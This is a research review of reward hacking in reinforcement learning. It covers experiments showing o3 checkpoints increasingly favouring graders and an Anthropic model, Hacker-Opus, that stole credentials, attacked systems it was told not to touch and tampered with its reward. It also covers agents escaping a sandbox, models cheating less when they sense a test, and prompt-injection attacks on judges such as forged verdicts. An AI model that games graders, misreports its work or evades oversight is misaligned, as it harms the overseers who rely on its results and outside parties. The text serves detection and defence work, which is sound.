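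Stating a new belief in the prompt works badly, because a capable model may disbelieve it or recognise a test. In one such experiment, a model sided with users because it expected graders to reward that choice. Højmark and colleagues instead used synthetic document fine-tuning, which trains a model on invented articles, memos and papers written as though some claim were true. They applied it in matched pairs:

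1. They chose a harmless feature of Python code, such as whether a program builds a list with a one-line "comprehension" or with a loop.
2. They generated about 4,600 documents in which OpenAI's automatic grader rewards comprehensions, and a similar set in which another authority, such as OpenAI's leadership, prefers loops.
3. They fine-tuned one copy of the model on both sets.
4. They fine-tuned a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
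5. They gave both copies programming tasks and compared how often each one used comprehensions.

If $R(G_f, D_{\neg f})$ is the rate of feature $f$ when the grader $G$ rewards it and the developer $D$ prefers the opposite, the measure is

$$\text{gap} = R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

For example, if the first copy uses comprehensions 90% of the time and the second 20%, the gap is 70 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that follows its developer has a negative gap, and one that ignores both has a gap near zero.

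The opposing authority is necessary because a model may treat one party's wishes as evidence of another's. When Højmark and colleagues described only one authority's preference, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law favoured comprehensions, inferred that the leadership must support EU law, and switched to comprehensions. When each option has an authority that favours it, that inference can't explain a shift towards the grader's preference.

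The documents also had to leave out how AI models behave, because a model imitating the described behaviour would have looked like it was seeking reward. A 2025 Anthropic experiment included such descriptions to test whether they alone would change behaviour. It trained models on documents describing a Claude that either often hacks rewards or never does.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b to please the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right authority for all three. On three other sets of tasks, it did so only for the grader and leadership versions, while the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The original gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader, and the user-pleasing habit was the weakest of the three, so the training may not have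 overcome the model's earlier preference.

### What capability training did to o3

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four o3 checkpoints, using three coding features and every pairing of the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law. Averaged over 14 sets of tasks, the gap in the grader's favour grew from the early to the late checkpoint in every pairing that included the grader, while the other pairings changed much less. The growth was clear on short Python tasks but mixed on two of the other main sets.

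They then replaced coding style with honesty. In a task called Broken Promises, the model must promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needs to finish the work. One copy had learned from its documents that the grader rewards finishing the task while the leadership wants honesty, and the other had learned the reverse.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewards finishing | Broke it when the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
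|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint was the more honest of the two when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, so an ordinary honesty test with such a grader would have ranked it as safer. The results were similar on a second task, which tempted the model to falsify regulatory reports.

Højmark and colleagues separately examined whether the rise could be explained by later checkpoints absorbing the documents better or by longer reasoning, and found that neither adequately accounted for it. The small changes in the other pairings don't rule out better absorption by themselves, because a model with no preference between users and EU law would show no gap however well it remembered the documents.

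More support comes from two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained with reinforcement learning on coding tasks until they cheated by editing the tests. On the comprehension feature, the average gap in the grader's favour was 86 points for the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b and 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5, the gaps were 15 and 2. The synthetic documents never mentioned editing tests, which suggests that the gpt-oss-120b model in particular had learned something broader than editing tests.

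The o3 evidence comes from a single training run of an older model, before any safety training, and mostly from short programming tasks. A small gap is also hard to interpret, because the fine-tuning may have failed to change the model's beliefs. The results are good evidence that capability training can increase reward-seeking, but they do not show how much remains in released models.

### Training on environments that reward cheating

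In August 2026, Anthropic reported a larger experiment on how reward hacking affects a model. The company trained an Opus-sized model with large-scale reinforcement learning on 80 production environments that the company knew were hackable. This was meant to approximate a real training run in which the developer had made little effort to prevent or detect hacks. The resulting model, Hacker-Opus, learned to hack at a high rate.

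Anthropic then tested it in simulations based on real incidents. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals in New Gray Swan Safety Tests* (Faisal, 2026) describes one from July 2026, in which OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity benchmark escaped their isolated environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to deceive the benchmark's automatic scorer.

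In a simulation of this incident, Hacker-Opus stole credentials and tried to obtain the answer key from Hugging Face. In another simulation, it attacked outside systems after describing them as real, even though it had been instructed not to touch them. In its written reasoning, the model was strongly concerned with satisfying the grader or scoring highly. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward function.

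Hacker-Opus appeared aligned when a test had no clear grader, or no misbehaviour that would score well. Anthropic found no evidence that it tried to preserve itself, sabotage research or seek reward beyond the current episode. This fits a model that pursues reward within each task, so many ordinary safety tests would miss the problem. In a separate assessment of cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release audits had not warned of misalignment this severe.

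Hacker-Opus's starting checkpoint never carried out an unauthorised attack, so the later training almost certainly caused the change. But that comparison alone does not show whether the cause was rewarded cheating or more reinforcement learning of any kind. Anthropic only tentatively concludes that reward hacking in training is a plausible risk factor behind the real incidents. The environments were also chosen for being hackable, so the experiment provides little evidence of how often ordinary training produces such a model.

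### Do the newest models cheat less?

Press reports in December 2026 said the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models rarely cheat. The primary source is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public set of safety results from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models. Its reward-hacking benchmark measures the share of runs in which an agent cheats on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer and crossing boundaries to reach a goal. In one run, an agent supposed to free up space in a shared store deleted a file another team was using. The table combines the tracker's figures with others that Faisal reports from it.

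| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Small differences mean little, because Gray Swan repeated each variant only five times. The interval for Claude Opus 5.5, for example, runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. The large differences are evidence that some developers have reduced this kind of cheating. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself, though it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

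Tests from a few months earlier looked much worse. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five models in a British government study cheated on cybersecurity tasks and that most would not admit it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) treats its rates as lower bounds because its automated monitor may miss some cases. In June 2026, METR recorded a higher cheating rate for GPT-5.6 Sol than for any other public model it had tested. The three organisations used different tasks and definitions, so their figures can't be combined into a trend.

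A low rate may mean that the model has come to care more about doing the task as intended, or that it has become better at recognising when a grader penalises cheating. Gray Swan's benchmark cannot distinguish these explanations, for the same reason that an honesty test would have favoured the late o3 checkpoint.

Some early evidence points to the second explanation for at least one model. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added a line to a task that tempts models to cheat, saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2 also cheated on a standard programming task with a weak grader, and it misdescribed some of its solutions in ways that at first looked like grading errors.

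This work took a few days, and the added line was tested in only one environment. A well-intentioned model might also read the line as a reminder of what its developer wants, an ambiguity that paired documents remove. Fable 5.2 cheated less than its predecessor even without the line, so the improvement does not depend entirely on an explicit warning.

Anthropic's audits suggest that awareness of being tested matters more widely. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that this awareness shaped a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. As cheema objects, Anthropic gives little indication of whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, readers can't tell how far to discount a good result.

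### From one grader to several

None of these studies isolates an intermediate evaluator. Højmark and colleagues described a single grader to their models, while the Hacker-Opus tests and Gray Swan's benchmark concern cheating on whole tasks. It is still unknown whether a policy can model a fact-checker, a critic and a judge separately and choose which one to fool.

A policy with enough information can probably reason about its graders. Some o3 checkpoints searched for grading scripts and read them. A script for the heat-pump pipeline would show that the critic never receives the retrieved pages and that the judge relies on the fact-checker's verdicts. A policy that read it could conclude that a misleading page would work better than persuasive prose, without trying both hundreds of times.

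A policy that sees only a final score of 6 cannot tell whether the fact-checker rejected a claim or the critic raised an objection. It would have to learn about the pipeline's components from its prompt, from readable logs or feedback, or from general knowledge of how developers build such systems. Deliberate exploits of intermediate evaluators are therefore most likely where the pipeline's design is visible or follows a familiar pattern.

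This also weakens measurements of propensity taken before training. Lyu and colleagues could count how often their small policy wrote a known pattern, but that count misses exploits that a stronger policy would devise after learning how a component works. Paired documents could test for this. One copy of a policy would learn that the fact-checker accepts any claim with a citation while the judge rewards accuracy, and another copy would learn the reverse. If the first copy added more empty citations than the second, its behaviour would depend on beliefs about that component, not just on a general tendency to seek high scores.

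## Detecting which evaluator is being exploited

Audits before training, such as the exposure measurements by Lyu and colleagues, cover only the exploits that someone thinks to test for. To catch the rest, developers have to monitor training and work out which component is giving undeserved reward.

### Why training records are not enough

A rising reward looks the same whether the policy is improving or exploiting an error. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, proved that even a complete training record is not generally enough to tell the two apart. Their record includes every prompt, answer and verdict, as well as the policy's weights and gradients.

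Suppose a verifier accepts answers A and B. A is correct, but B may be correct or wrong. The verifier gives the same verdicts either way, so training runs identically and leaves the same record. A monitor that uses only this record will raise an alarm equally often in both cases. A correction that makes B rarer reduces errors if B is wrong, but suppresses a right answer if B is correct.

The proof assumes that only the verdicts carry information about correctness. A person who reads the answers brings outside knowledge and may see that B is wrong. Detection therefore needs a second source of information, such as human labels, an exact checker or another model.

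### Comparing two evaluators

The basic test is to score the same answers with both the evaluator that supplies the reward and a reference evaluator that has no effect on training. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) did this every 20 steps while training Qwen3-8B on medical questions. GPT-4o mini supplied the reward by checking each answer against a rubric, a list of weighted criteria. The reference was Claude Sonnet 4.6, which cost 20 times as much and was too expensive to use on every training answer.

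On a separate set of medical questions, the training judge's score and the reference score both rose at first. The reference score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. The gap between them grew from 29 to 44 points.

Yang and colleagues look for this divergence and ignore the size of the gap. A judge that always scores 29 points too high has a higher curve, but a constant bias cannot make one curve rise while the other falls. They also record the overclaim fraction, the share of criteria that the training judge marks as met and the reference rejects. A reference whose errors change with the policy's style could still produce a false divergence, so they examine the answers too, which have become more alike and more formulaic.

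Other traces can indicate the type of fault. In the access-control experiment by Arunkumar and colleagues, padding increased the number of named features, and a verifier that ignored reasons produced a lack of differences within groups. Random misreading kept the training score below the exact reward, while every step still gave a learning signal.

### The exploitation rate

A rubric reward adds up verdicts on many criteria, so a policy can gain from one wrong verdict even if the rest are correct. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured this criterion by criterion in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Their reference was a panel of three models from different developers: GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6.

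The exploitation rate is the share of newly earned credit that the whole panel rejects:

$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\sum_k w_k N_k J_k}{\sum_k w_k N_k}$$

The sum runs over the criteria for all test prompts. Here $w_k$ is a criterion's weight, $N_k$ is 1 if the training verifier credits the criterion now but did not 25 steps earlier, and $J_k$ is 1 if all three panel members reject it. If the newly credited criteria are worth 20 points and all three panel members reject criteria worth 8 of those points, the rate is 40%.

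Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO, using either a weak or a strong verifier:

| Training verifier | Subject | Agreement with the panel | Exploitation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | Medicine | 82.9% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o mini | Science | 75.8% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Medicine | 92.1% | 15% to 21%, no upward trend |
| gpt-oss-120b | Science | 92.1% | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

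With the weak medical verifier, policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points. The same split appeared on HealthBench, an outside medical benchmark, where the policy trained with the weak verifier peaked at step 200 and then lost a quarter of its gain, while the one trained with the strong verifier kept its gain.

The rise in the share of new credits that are wrong is better evidence of exploitation than its level. Answers vary between checkpoints and verifiers make random mistakes, so some wrong credits look new even though the policy has learned nothing. This could explain part of the initial 39%. The share can also rise because the policy runs out of real improvements, leaving errors to make up more of the new credits. Each setting had only one training run.

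Mahmoud and colleagues also sorted 53,447 wrong credits by cause. In 36% of them, the answer met only part of a criterion. For example, a verifier might mark "says that heat pumps lose efficiency in the cold and explains why" as met when the answer mentions the loss but doesn't explain it. In another 35%, the verifier credited something that the answer did not state, and in 29% it accepted a loosely related point. The weak verifier made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the three causes occurred in nearly the same proportions for both.

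Running a panel of three large models at every checkpoint is expensive, so the researchers also tested a measure that needs no outside judge. The policy writes answers with the rubric in its prompt, and the researchers measure how much less probable those answers are when the rubric is removed. The difference shrinks as the policy learns to write such answers without the rubric. In all four main runs, this measure reached its best value within 100 steps of the panel's peak score, so it could help developers decide when to stop training, but it does not show which criterion is at fault.

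### When the rubric is at fault

A verifier can apply a rubric correctly and still reward worse answers if the rubric leaves out something important. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore checked for verifier errors and rubric gaps separately. They compared the training verifier with the panel on the same rubric to find verifier errors, then compared the panel's preferences with and without the rubric to find what the rubric missed.

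In the medical run with the strong verifier, the panel preferred the trained policy's answers on 85.8% of prompts when judging with the rubric, but preferred the starting model's answers on 78.4% when judging without it. On a seven-point scale, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

The likely cause is that 90.2% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, while only 8.6% depended on claims being true or on leaving something out. The policy learned to write longer answers with more claims, including more false ones. Mahmoud and colleagues did not retrain with a different balance of criteria, so this explanation is untested. A more accurate verifier would not close such a gap, because the rubrics would still mostly reward including more.

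### Planting a known bias

Tests of detection methods need runs in which the start of the exploit is known. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, created such runs by adding a bonus to an ordinary judge's score:

$$r = r_{\text{clean}} + 0.5\,b$$

A second judge sets $b$ to 1 if the answer has a chosen feature, such as certain words, a friendly closing, self-praise or a fixed three-part format. The sandbox logs the two scores separately, so the researchers know how much reward comes from the planted bias.

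Researchers trained Qwen3-4B on instruction-following and health questions, and the policy exploited the bias in six of eight combinations. They dated the onset of exploitation to the step when both the average bonus and the feature's frequency among high-scoring answers passed set thresholds. Because any threshold is somewhat arbitrary, they tried 12 pairs of thresholds and used the most common result.

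A language-model agent then had to work out when each shortcut began, using only the prompts, answers, total scores and rubrics. It compared early and late answers, guessed what the shortcut was, used code to measure how often it appeared, and narrowed the search to the training steps where it spread.

| Planted feature | Task | Onset (range across thresholds) | Agent's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
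| Self-praise | Instructions | 478 (478–492) | 482 |
| Certain words | Instructions | 116 (115–161) | 132 |
| Three-part format | Instructions | 301 (301–443) | 383 |
| Certain words | Health | 91 (91–95) | 86 |
| Friendly closing | Health | 68 (68–79) | 75 |
| Self-praise | Health | 460 (460–466) | 454 |

The estimates were off by 20 steps on average, mostly because the format bias spread gradually. The analysis cost about five cents per run. A simpler monitor that read samples from one step at a time missed three of the six exploits, and giving it the scores did not help.

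The agent was better at finding when an exploit began than at identifying it. It noticed the phrase "feel free" spreading through the health answers but labelled the exploit as length inflation. A version built on another model dated the start of the self-praise in health answers to within one step but called it a format template. A developer who trusted that label would have repaired the wrong part of the reward.

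All six runs contained an exploit, so these results do not show how often the agent would raise a false alarm. The planted features are also visible in the text, while a false claim supported by a bad web page may leave no such pattern.

### A formatting exploit found by accident

*When the Judge Gets Played* (Su, 2026) describes an exploit that nobody planted. One of 16 runs in a study of reward mixtures trained Qwen3-4B only on HotpotQA, a set of factual questions. GPT-4o compared each answer with a reference answer. Starting around step 400, the policy's accuracy on SimpleQA, a separate factual test that GPT-4o also graded, jumped from about 5% to about 95%.

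At the end of training, Su checked a fixed sample of 150 SimpleQA questions. GPT-4o marked 31.3% of the answers correct, but only 6.7% of the answers contained the reference answer, and 85% of those marked correct did not contain it. For the starting model, GPT-4o marked 5.3% correct, and 8.0% contained the reference answer. The 31.3% is much lower than the 95% shown on the training curve, and Su does not explain the difference.

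To rule out random grading errors, Su had GPT-4o grade the same answers five more times. The results stayed between 32.0% and 34.0%, and 95% to 97% of individual answers received the same grade every time, so the judge's mistake was consistent.

The policy had started adding headings, bullet points and invented "Key context" sections. So Su had GPT-4o reformat answers from several models without changing their content, then graded them again. Su repeated the reformatting with a second model. The table shows the share of answers marked correct.

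| Answers from | Test | Original | Reformatted by GPT-4o | Reformatted by the second model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | SimpleQA | 5.3% | 17.3% | 20.0% |
| Exploiting policy | SimpleQA | 31.3% | 41.3% | 30.0% |
| Starting model | HotpotQA | 24.0% | 31.3% | 36.0% |
| Exploiting policy | HotpotQA | 50.7% | 46.7% | 45.3% |

Reformatting always raised the starting model's score and lowered the exploiting policy's in three of four cases. This fits Su's explanation that the policy had already found a style the judge favoured, but the 10-point rise in the fourth case does not.

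On SimpleQA, reformatting added 12 to 15 points to the starting model's score, about half of the 26-point difference between the two models. The reformatting models might also have corrected some answers, and Su does not report how many of the reformatted answers contained the reference answer. The case is strong evidence that the judge was wrong, but weaker evidence that formatting explains the whole gain. Removing the formatting from the exploiting policy's answers would have tested that explanation more directly.

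Su then switched to a five-line grading prompt and saw no further exploits. However, only one of the 16 original runs had produced an exploit, and the new judge grades both training and evaluation, so a gradual exploit could be mistaken for progress.

### Replacing one component at a time

Su had only one judge, but in a pipeline with several evaluators, a gap between the training score and the reference score shows that something is wrong without showing where. *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (Nushi, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) introduces a way to locate faults in machine learning systems with several components. People correct one component's output, the rest of the system runs again with the correction, and other people rate the new result.

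One study measured how much a photo-captioning program improved when each of its components was corrected. One component listed the objects in the picture, another wrote possible captions, and a third chose the best. Correcting the final choice helped most, improving the system by 27%. Correcting the object detector, which the designers had expected to matter most, improved it by 18%, and correcting the captions improved it by 3%.

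No policy was trying to exploit that program, but the method carries over to a reward pipeline:

1. Log every component's input and output for each answer, including the prompt and model version it used.
2. Choose answers from a checkpoint before the gap began to grow and from a later one.
3. Replace one component's output with a trusted version, such as a hand-checked verdict.
4. Run every later component again and record how much the score drops.
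5. Restore the original output and repeat with the next component.
6. Compare the drops at the two checkpoints, because every evaluator makes some mistakes before any exploitation.

The fourth step matters because a corrected output can change everything that follows it. *CausalFlow* (2026) uses the same principle to diagnose failed agents, replacing one step and rerunning all the later ones. *SETA* (2026) warns that blaming the first component that made an error can be misleading. The judge might have given the same score without that error.

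To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the judge's average score for 200 answers in the heat-pump pipeline rises from 6.0 early in training to 8.1 later, while the reference evaluator's rises only from 5.3 to 5.6. The gap between them has grown by 1.8 points.

| Replacement | Early score | Late score | Early drop | Late drop | Increase in drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.0 | 8.1 | – | – | – |
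| Complete list of claims | 5.8 | 7.8 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Reliable web passages | 5.8 | 6.6 | 0.2 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Hand-checked verdicts | 5.6 | 6.2 | 0.4 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| Hand-written objections | 5.9 | 7.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| All of these | 5.4 | 5.9 | 0.6 | 2.2 | 1.6 |

Replacing the fact-checker's verdicts with correct ones removes 1.5 points of the growth, so most of the undeserved reward passes through the fact-checker. But giving the same fact-checker reliable passages removes 1.3 points, so the policy is mainly exploiting the choice of sources. A better fact-checker might help little if it reads the same bad pages.

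Correcting everything upstream still leaves the judge's scores for the late answers 0.3 above the reference. That gap could come from the judge, its instructions or an error in the reference. A large gap would suggest a problem like the one in the medical rubrics, where correct verdicts still added up to a misleading score.

Small differences in such a table may be noise. If the drop for individual answers has a standard deviation of 2 points, the average over 200 answers has a standard error of about 0.14, so an increase of 0.1 would be indistinguishable from noise. Grading the same answers repeatedly, as in Su's case, shows how much of the variation comes from the judge.

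An average drop also doesn't show how much the fault affects training, because GRPO updates depend only on reward differences within a group. So the replacement test should also record whether the order within each group changes.

### When faults interact

Replacing one component at a time can miss a fault that two components share. Suppose the fact-checker and the critic both overlook a false claim, and the judge lowers its score from 9 to 4 only if both report a problem. Correcting either one alone leaves the score at 9, so the test detects neither error, even though correcting both would lower the score to 4.

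The solution is to replace pairs of components as well as single ones. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026), which diagnoses failed agents, accounts for these joint effects by estimating Shapley values. A component's Shapley value is the average effect of replacing it, taken over every order in which the replacements could happen. In this example, the first replacement removes no points and the second removes 5, whichever component goes first, so each component's value is 2.5. The number of combinations doubles with each added component, so only a sample can be tested in large pipelines.

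Correcting a component can also make the final result worse. In the captioning program, Nushi and colleagues removed a wrongly detected computer from the object list for a picture of a teddy bear wearing glasses. The caption writer assigned a low probability to a bear in glasses and described a person instead. A judge adapted to a fact-checker's usual mistakes could likewise perform worse when given correct verdicts. So a small or negative drop does not prove that a component is sound.

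Developers can test a suspected evaluator on its own by giving it cases with known answers. Froger and colleagues tested their verifier for phone tasks on altered versions of correct action sequences, some still correct and some not. For the heat-pump pipeline, the cases should include pages like those the policy cites late in training.

### When the reference has the same blind spot

All these comparisons assume that the reference evaluator does not share the training evaluator's errors. The policies that learned to write fake platform rules fooled their training judge, the reference evaluator and GPT-4.1, so the gap between training and reference scores did not reveal the exploit.

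A panel from several developers reduces this risk but does not remove it. Mahmoud and colleagues measured how well their panel members agreed with medical and science experts. The members scored between 79.4 and 81.3 out of 100, and the strong training verifier scored 80.1 and 80.2. The panel was no better than the verifier on this test, so its usefulness depends on making different mistakes from the verifier. The exploitation rate also counts only unanimous rejections, so it can fall if the policy learns to fool even one panel member.

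The problem may grow as policies improve. In a small exploratory test, Zhang found that two frontier models were poor at recognising that their own programs were wrong when those programs had passed weak tests. Even the best-scoring judge did much worse on these programs than on a weaker model's errors.

Disagreement between two evaluators doesn't show which one is wrong. *SeekJudge* (Wan, Zhang et al., 2026) compared a language-model judge with programmed rules on about 1,000 attempts at computer tasks. The two disagreed on 71 attempts, and people who rechecked those without knowing either verdict agreed with the judge more often than with the rules. A developer who assumed the rules were correct would have attributed many of their mistakes to the judge.

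Even an exact reference can hide an exploit if it yields only one number. When Arunkumar and colleagues tested their padding policy on real access-control rules, its combined score of 0.779 was the highest of any model. The policy named nearly every feature, so its recall of 0.965 made up for its low precision. Reporting precision separately exposed the padding, because the policy's 0.702 tied for the lowest of any model.

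A reference that works differently from the evaluator can be more useful than a stronger model of the same kind. Su's search for the reference answer misses paraphrases and is much cruder than GPT-4o, but headings and bullet points cannot make it accept a wrong answer. People can also check a random sample of high-scoring answers by hand, but finding rare exploits requires a large sample. If 2% of those answers contain an exploit, a sample of 50 has a 36% chance of including none, and a sample of about 150 reduces that chance to 5%.

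## Isolating evaluators from the policy and from each other

Once a developer knows which evaluator a policy is exploiting, one remedy is to cut off the route to it. Isolation means controlling what each component can read, write and cite. In the heat-pump pipeline, the limits might look like this:

| Component | Can read | Can write | Can cite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | The question and public web pages | The answer | Public pages, but no files of its own |
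| Claim extractor | The answer | A list of sentences copied from the answer | The answer |
| Retriever | The claims | Stored copies of web pages | Pages that the policy cannot edit |
| Fact-checker | One claim and its passages | A verdict from a fixed list | Numbered passages |
| Critic | The question and the answer | Types of objection from a fixed list | Numbered sentences in the answer |
| Judge | The question, the answer, the verdicts and the objections | A score | The verdicts and the objections |

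Some of these limits protect the evaluators from the policy by preventing it from reading their instructions or editing their sources. Others protect the evaluators from each other. For example, the fact-checker handles one claim at a time, so text planted in one claim cannot affect its verdict on the next.

### Passing on only the answer

A policy can persuade an evaluator only with text the evaluator receives. Many pipelines therefore extract the final answer, such as the boxed result of a mathematics solution, and pass only that to the matcher. This keeps self-praise, forged reviews and confident but empty reasoning out of the matcher's input. With a strict extractor, a response containing only "Thought process:" has no final answer and receives no reward.

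Very short exploits can survive extraction, because a lone "{" fits in an answer box just as a number does. Claims extracted from long answers are free text, so they can carry exploits too. For example, "An independent review confirmed that heat pumps lose no efficiency at −25 °C" is a factual claim that also contains a forged verdict. There is little direct evidence on how much extraction helps during training.

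The program that extracts the score from a judge's written verdict can also become a target. Gros and Gleave (2026) saw this in *Evaluating using Mock Tool Calls to Quarantine Untrusted Prompt Inputs*, where the program took the first number in square brackets. An attack could therefore succeed by getting the judge to repeat a bracketed 10 early in its reply, even if the judge went on to give a 1. Taking the last bracketed number instead often made attacks much less successful. One judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, often used a slightly different format, and the program could read only 32% to 72% of its verdicts, depending on the prompt's layout.

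Extraction also causes pipelines to reject correct answers. *SecOPD* (Peng, Lian et al., 2026) examined 46 mathematics problems that a model solved before it was trained to resist prompt injection but failed afterwards. In 12 of them, the new answer was correct but the scoring program failed to extract it or rejected its format. In reinforcement learning, such failures push the policy towards whatever format the extractor handles best.

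Claims can also lose their meaning outside their paragraph. An evaluator can't check "It loses a third of its output" without knowing which heat pump and what temperature the claim refers to. The extractor can rewrite the claim to include the missing details, but text planted in the answer could then influence what it writes. Copying exact sentences is safer but preserves less context.

### Separating instructions from the text under evaluation

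Ordinary software can mark part of a computer's memory as data, and the processor will not run it as code. *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (2025) explains that language models lack this barrier because they choose their next action based on everything in their context. Developers approximate the barrier by putting trusted instructions and untrusted text in messages with different labels, and often train the model to ignore instructions in the untrusted messages.

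Even perfect separation would not stop forged verdicts or false claims, because neither has to contain an instruction. *PIArena* (2026), a platform for testing defences, found this limit in question answering, where an attacker who wants a wrong answer can supply false information instead of an instruction.

Gros and Gleave tested separation on judges by presenting the answer under evaluation as the result of an invented tool, because tool results, such as those from web searches, usually have the least authority of any message source. In each search for an attack, another language model had seven rounds to write a single attack that would work on any question. Gros and Gleave then tested the best attack from each search on 60 new questions. The table shows the attacks' average success rates against judges grading arithmetic. The warnings told the judge not to trust the answer.

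| Judge | Everything in one message | Answer in a tool result | Warning, no tool | Warning and tool result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 28% | 60% | 2% | 63% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 58% | 91% | 36% | 28% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 43% | 91% | 52% | 85% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 48% | 53% | 34% | 15% |
| Qwen3 8B | 89% | 100% | 81% | 99% |

Across three tasks and seven judges, the tool format made attacks more successful in 29 of 60 comparisons and less successful in one. The rest were inconclusive, partly because results varied widely between searches. Many successful attacks included a claim that the answer had already passed a check. Gros and Gleave suggest that models learn to rely on tool results because the search results and program outputs they see in training are usually reliable. If so, a label meant to mark text as untrusted can make a forged verdict more convincing.

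Filtering the text before the judge reads it doesn't solve the problem either. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* reports that attacks on judges succeeded 63.7% of the time despite a filter for instructions.

Many defences look strong only because their developers tested them on a fixed list of attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 defences with attackers that adapt to each one, and broke them all. Marking off text with special delimiters had limited fixed attacks to about 1% success, but an adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time. An attacker trained with GRPO always beat StruQ, a method that trains a model to obey only a designated instruction field. Against Meta-SecAlign, a later method of this kind, the attack success rate rose from 2% with fixed attacks to 96% with adaptive ones.

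SecOPD, the training method behind the 46 mathematics problems, has held up better. The model answers a prompt that contains an injected instruction. A frozen copy of the original model then scores each token of that answer, but with the injection removed from its own input. The advantage of token $z_t$ is

$$A_t = \log \pi_{\text{original}}(z_t \mid \text{clean input}) - \log \pi_{\text{trained}}(z_t \mid \text{attacked input})$$

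Both probabilities also depend on the tokens written so far. Tokens that make sense only as a response to the injection get a negative advantage, while the rest of the answer keeps its credit, unlike in ordinary GRPO.

Peng, Lian and colleagues compared this method with others on Qwen3.6-27B. For each version of the model, they trained a separate attacker with reinforcement learning and gave it ten attempts per example.

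| Defence | Success of fixed attacks | Success of trained attacker | Average score on seven ordinary tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | 97.9% | 88.1% |
| Meta-SecAlign | 28.9% | 94.0% | 88.5% |
| GRPO | 15.0% | 61.2% | 83.1% |
| SecOPD | 1.3% | 9.0% | 88.1% |

These are strong results, but the model was following ordinary instructions, not judging answers. The method also assumes that the system can distinguish trusted text from untrusted text. A judge still has to process the untrusted answer to evaluate it, which leaves room for forged verdicts.

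The effect of a 9% success rate depends on how many other answers pass. Under GRPO, an injection that worked that often would die out on questions where 21% of answers pass, but it could spread on questions the policy almost never solves.

*Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) links training against prompt injection to false refusals, suppressed reasoning and poorer results on harmless inputs. A judge trained this way might mark down a good answer about prompt writing because the answer quotes an instruction.

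None of these studies trained a policy against a judge that used the defence. The attackers trained with reinforcement learning come closest, but they were rewarded only for planting instructions. A policy can also earn reward by answering well, and may never produce an injection.

### Running checks beyond the policy's reach

A policy that can edit the program that checks its work can make that program accept wrong answers. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), models trained on arithmetic problems could rewrite the file that tested their answers. When the training prompt described this loophole, they exploited it almost 100% of the time, but that figure doesn't measure how often they would have found it unprompted.

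The tests should run in a separate environment, on a copy of the policy's work, with files that the policy cannot change. The policy's program must also be unable to interfere with the test run, for example by exiting early with a success code, which *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) lists as a known exploit. The policy also shouldn't be able to read the solution. Many programming tasks come from real software projects, and a careless copy of a project can include later versions that contain the fix.

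*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on multi-step tasks with a grader outside the agent's environment. The grader reads only the output folder and recomputes the results on hidden data. In one run, DeepSeek-R1-Zero read a script that checked submissions and worked out that the script never opened the trained model file. The agent then made up plausible accuracy figures and submitted an empty file. The script accepted the submission, but the grader detected the fabrication when it recomputed the results.

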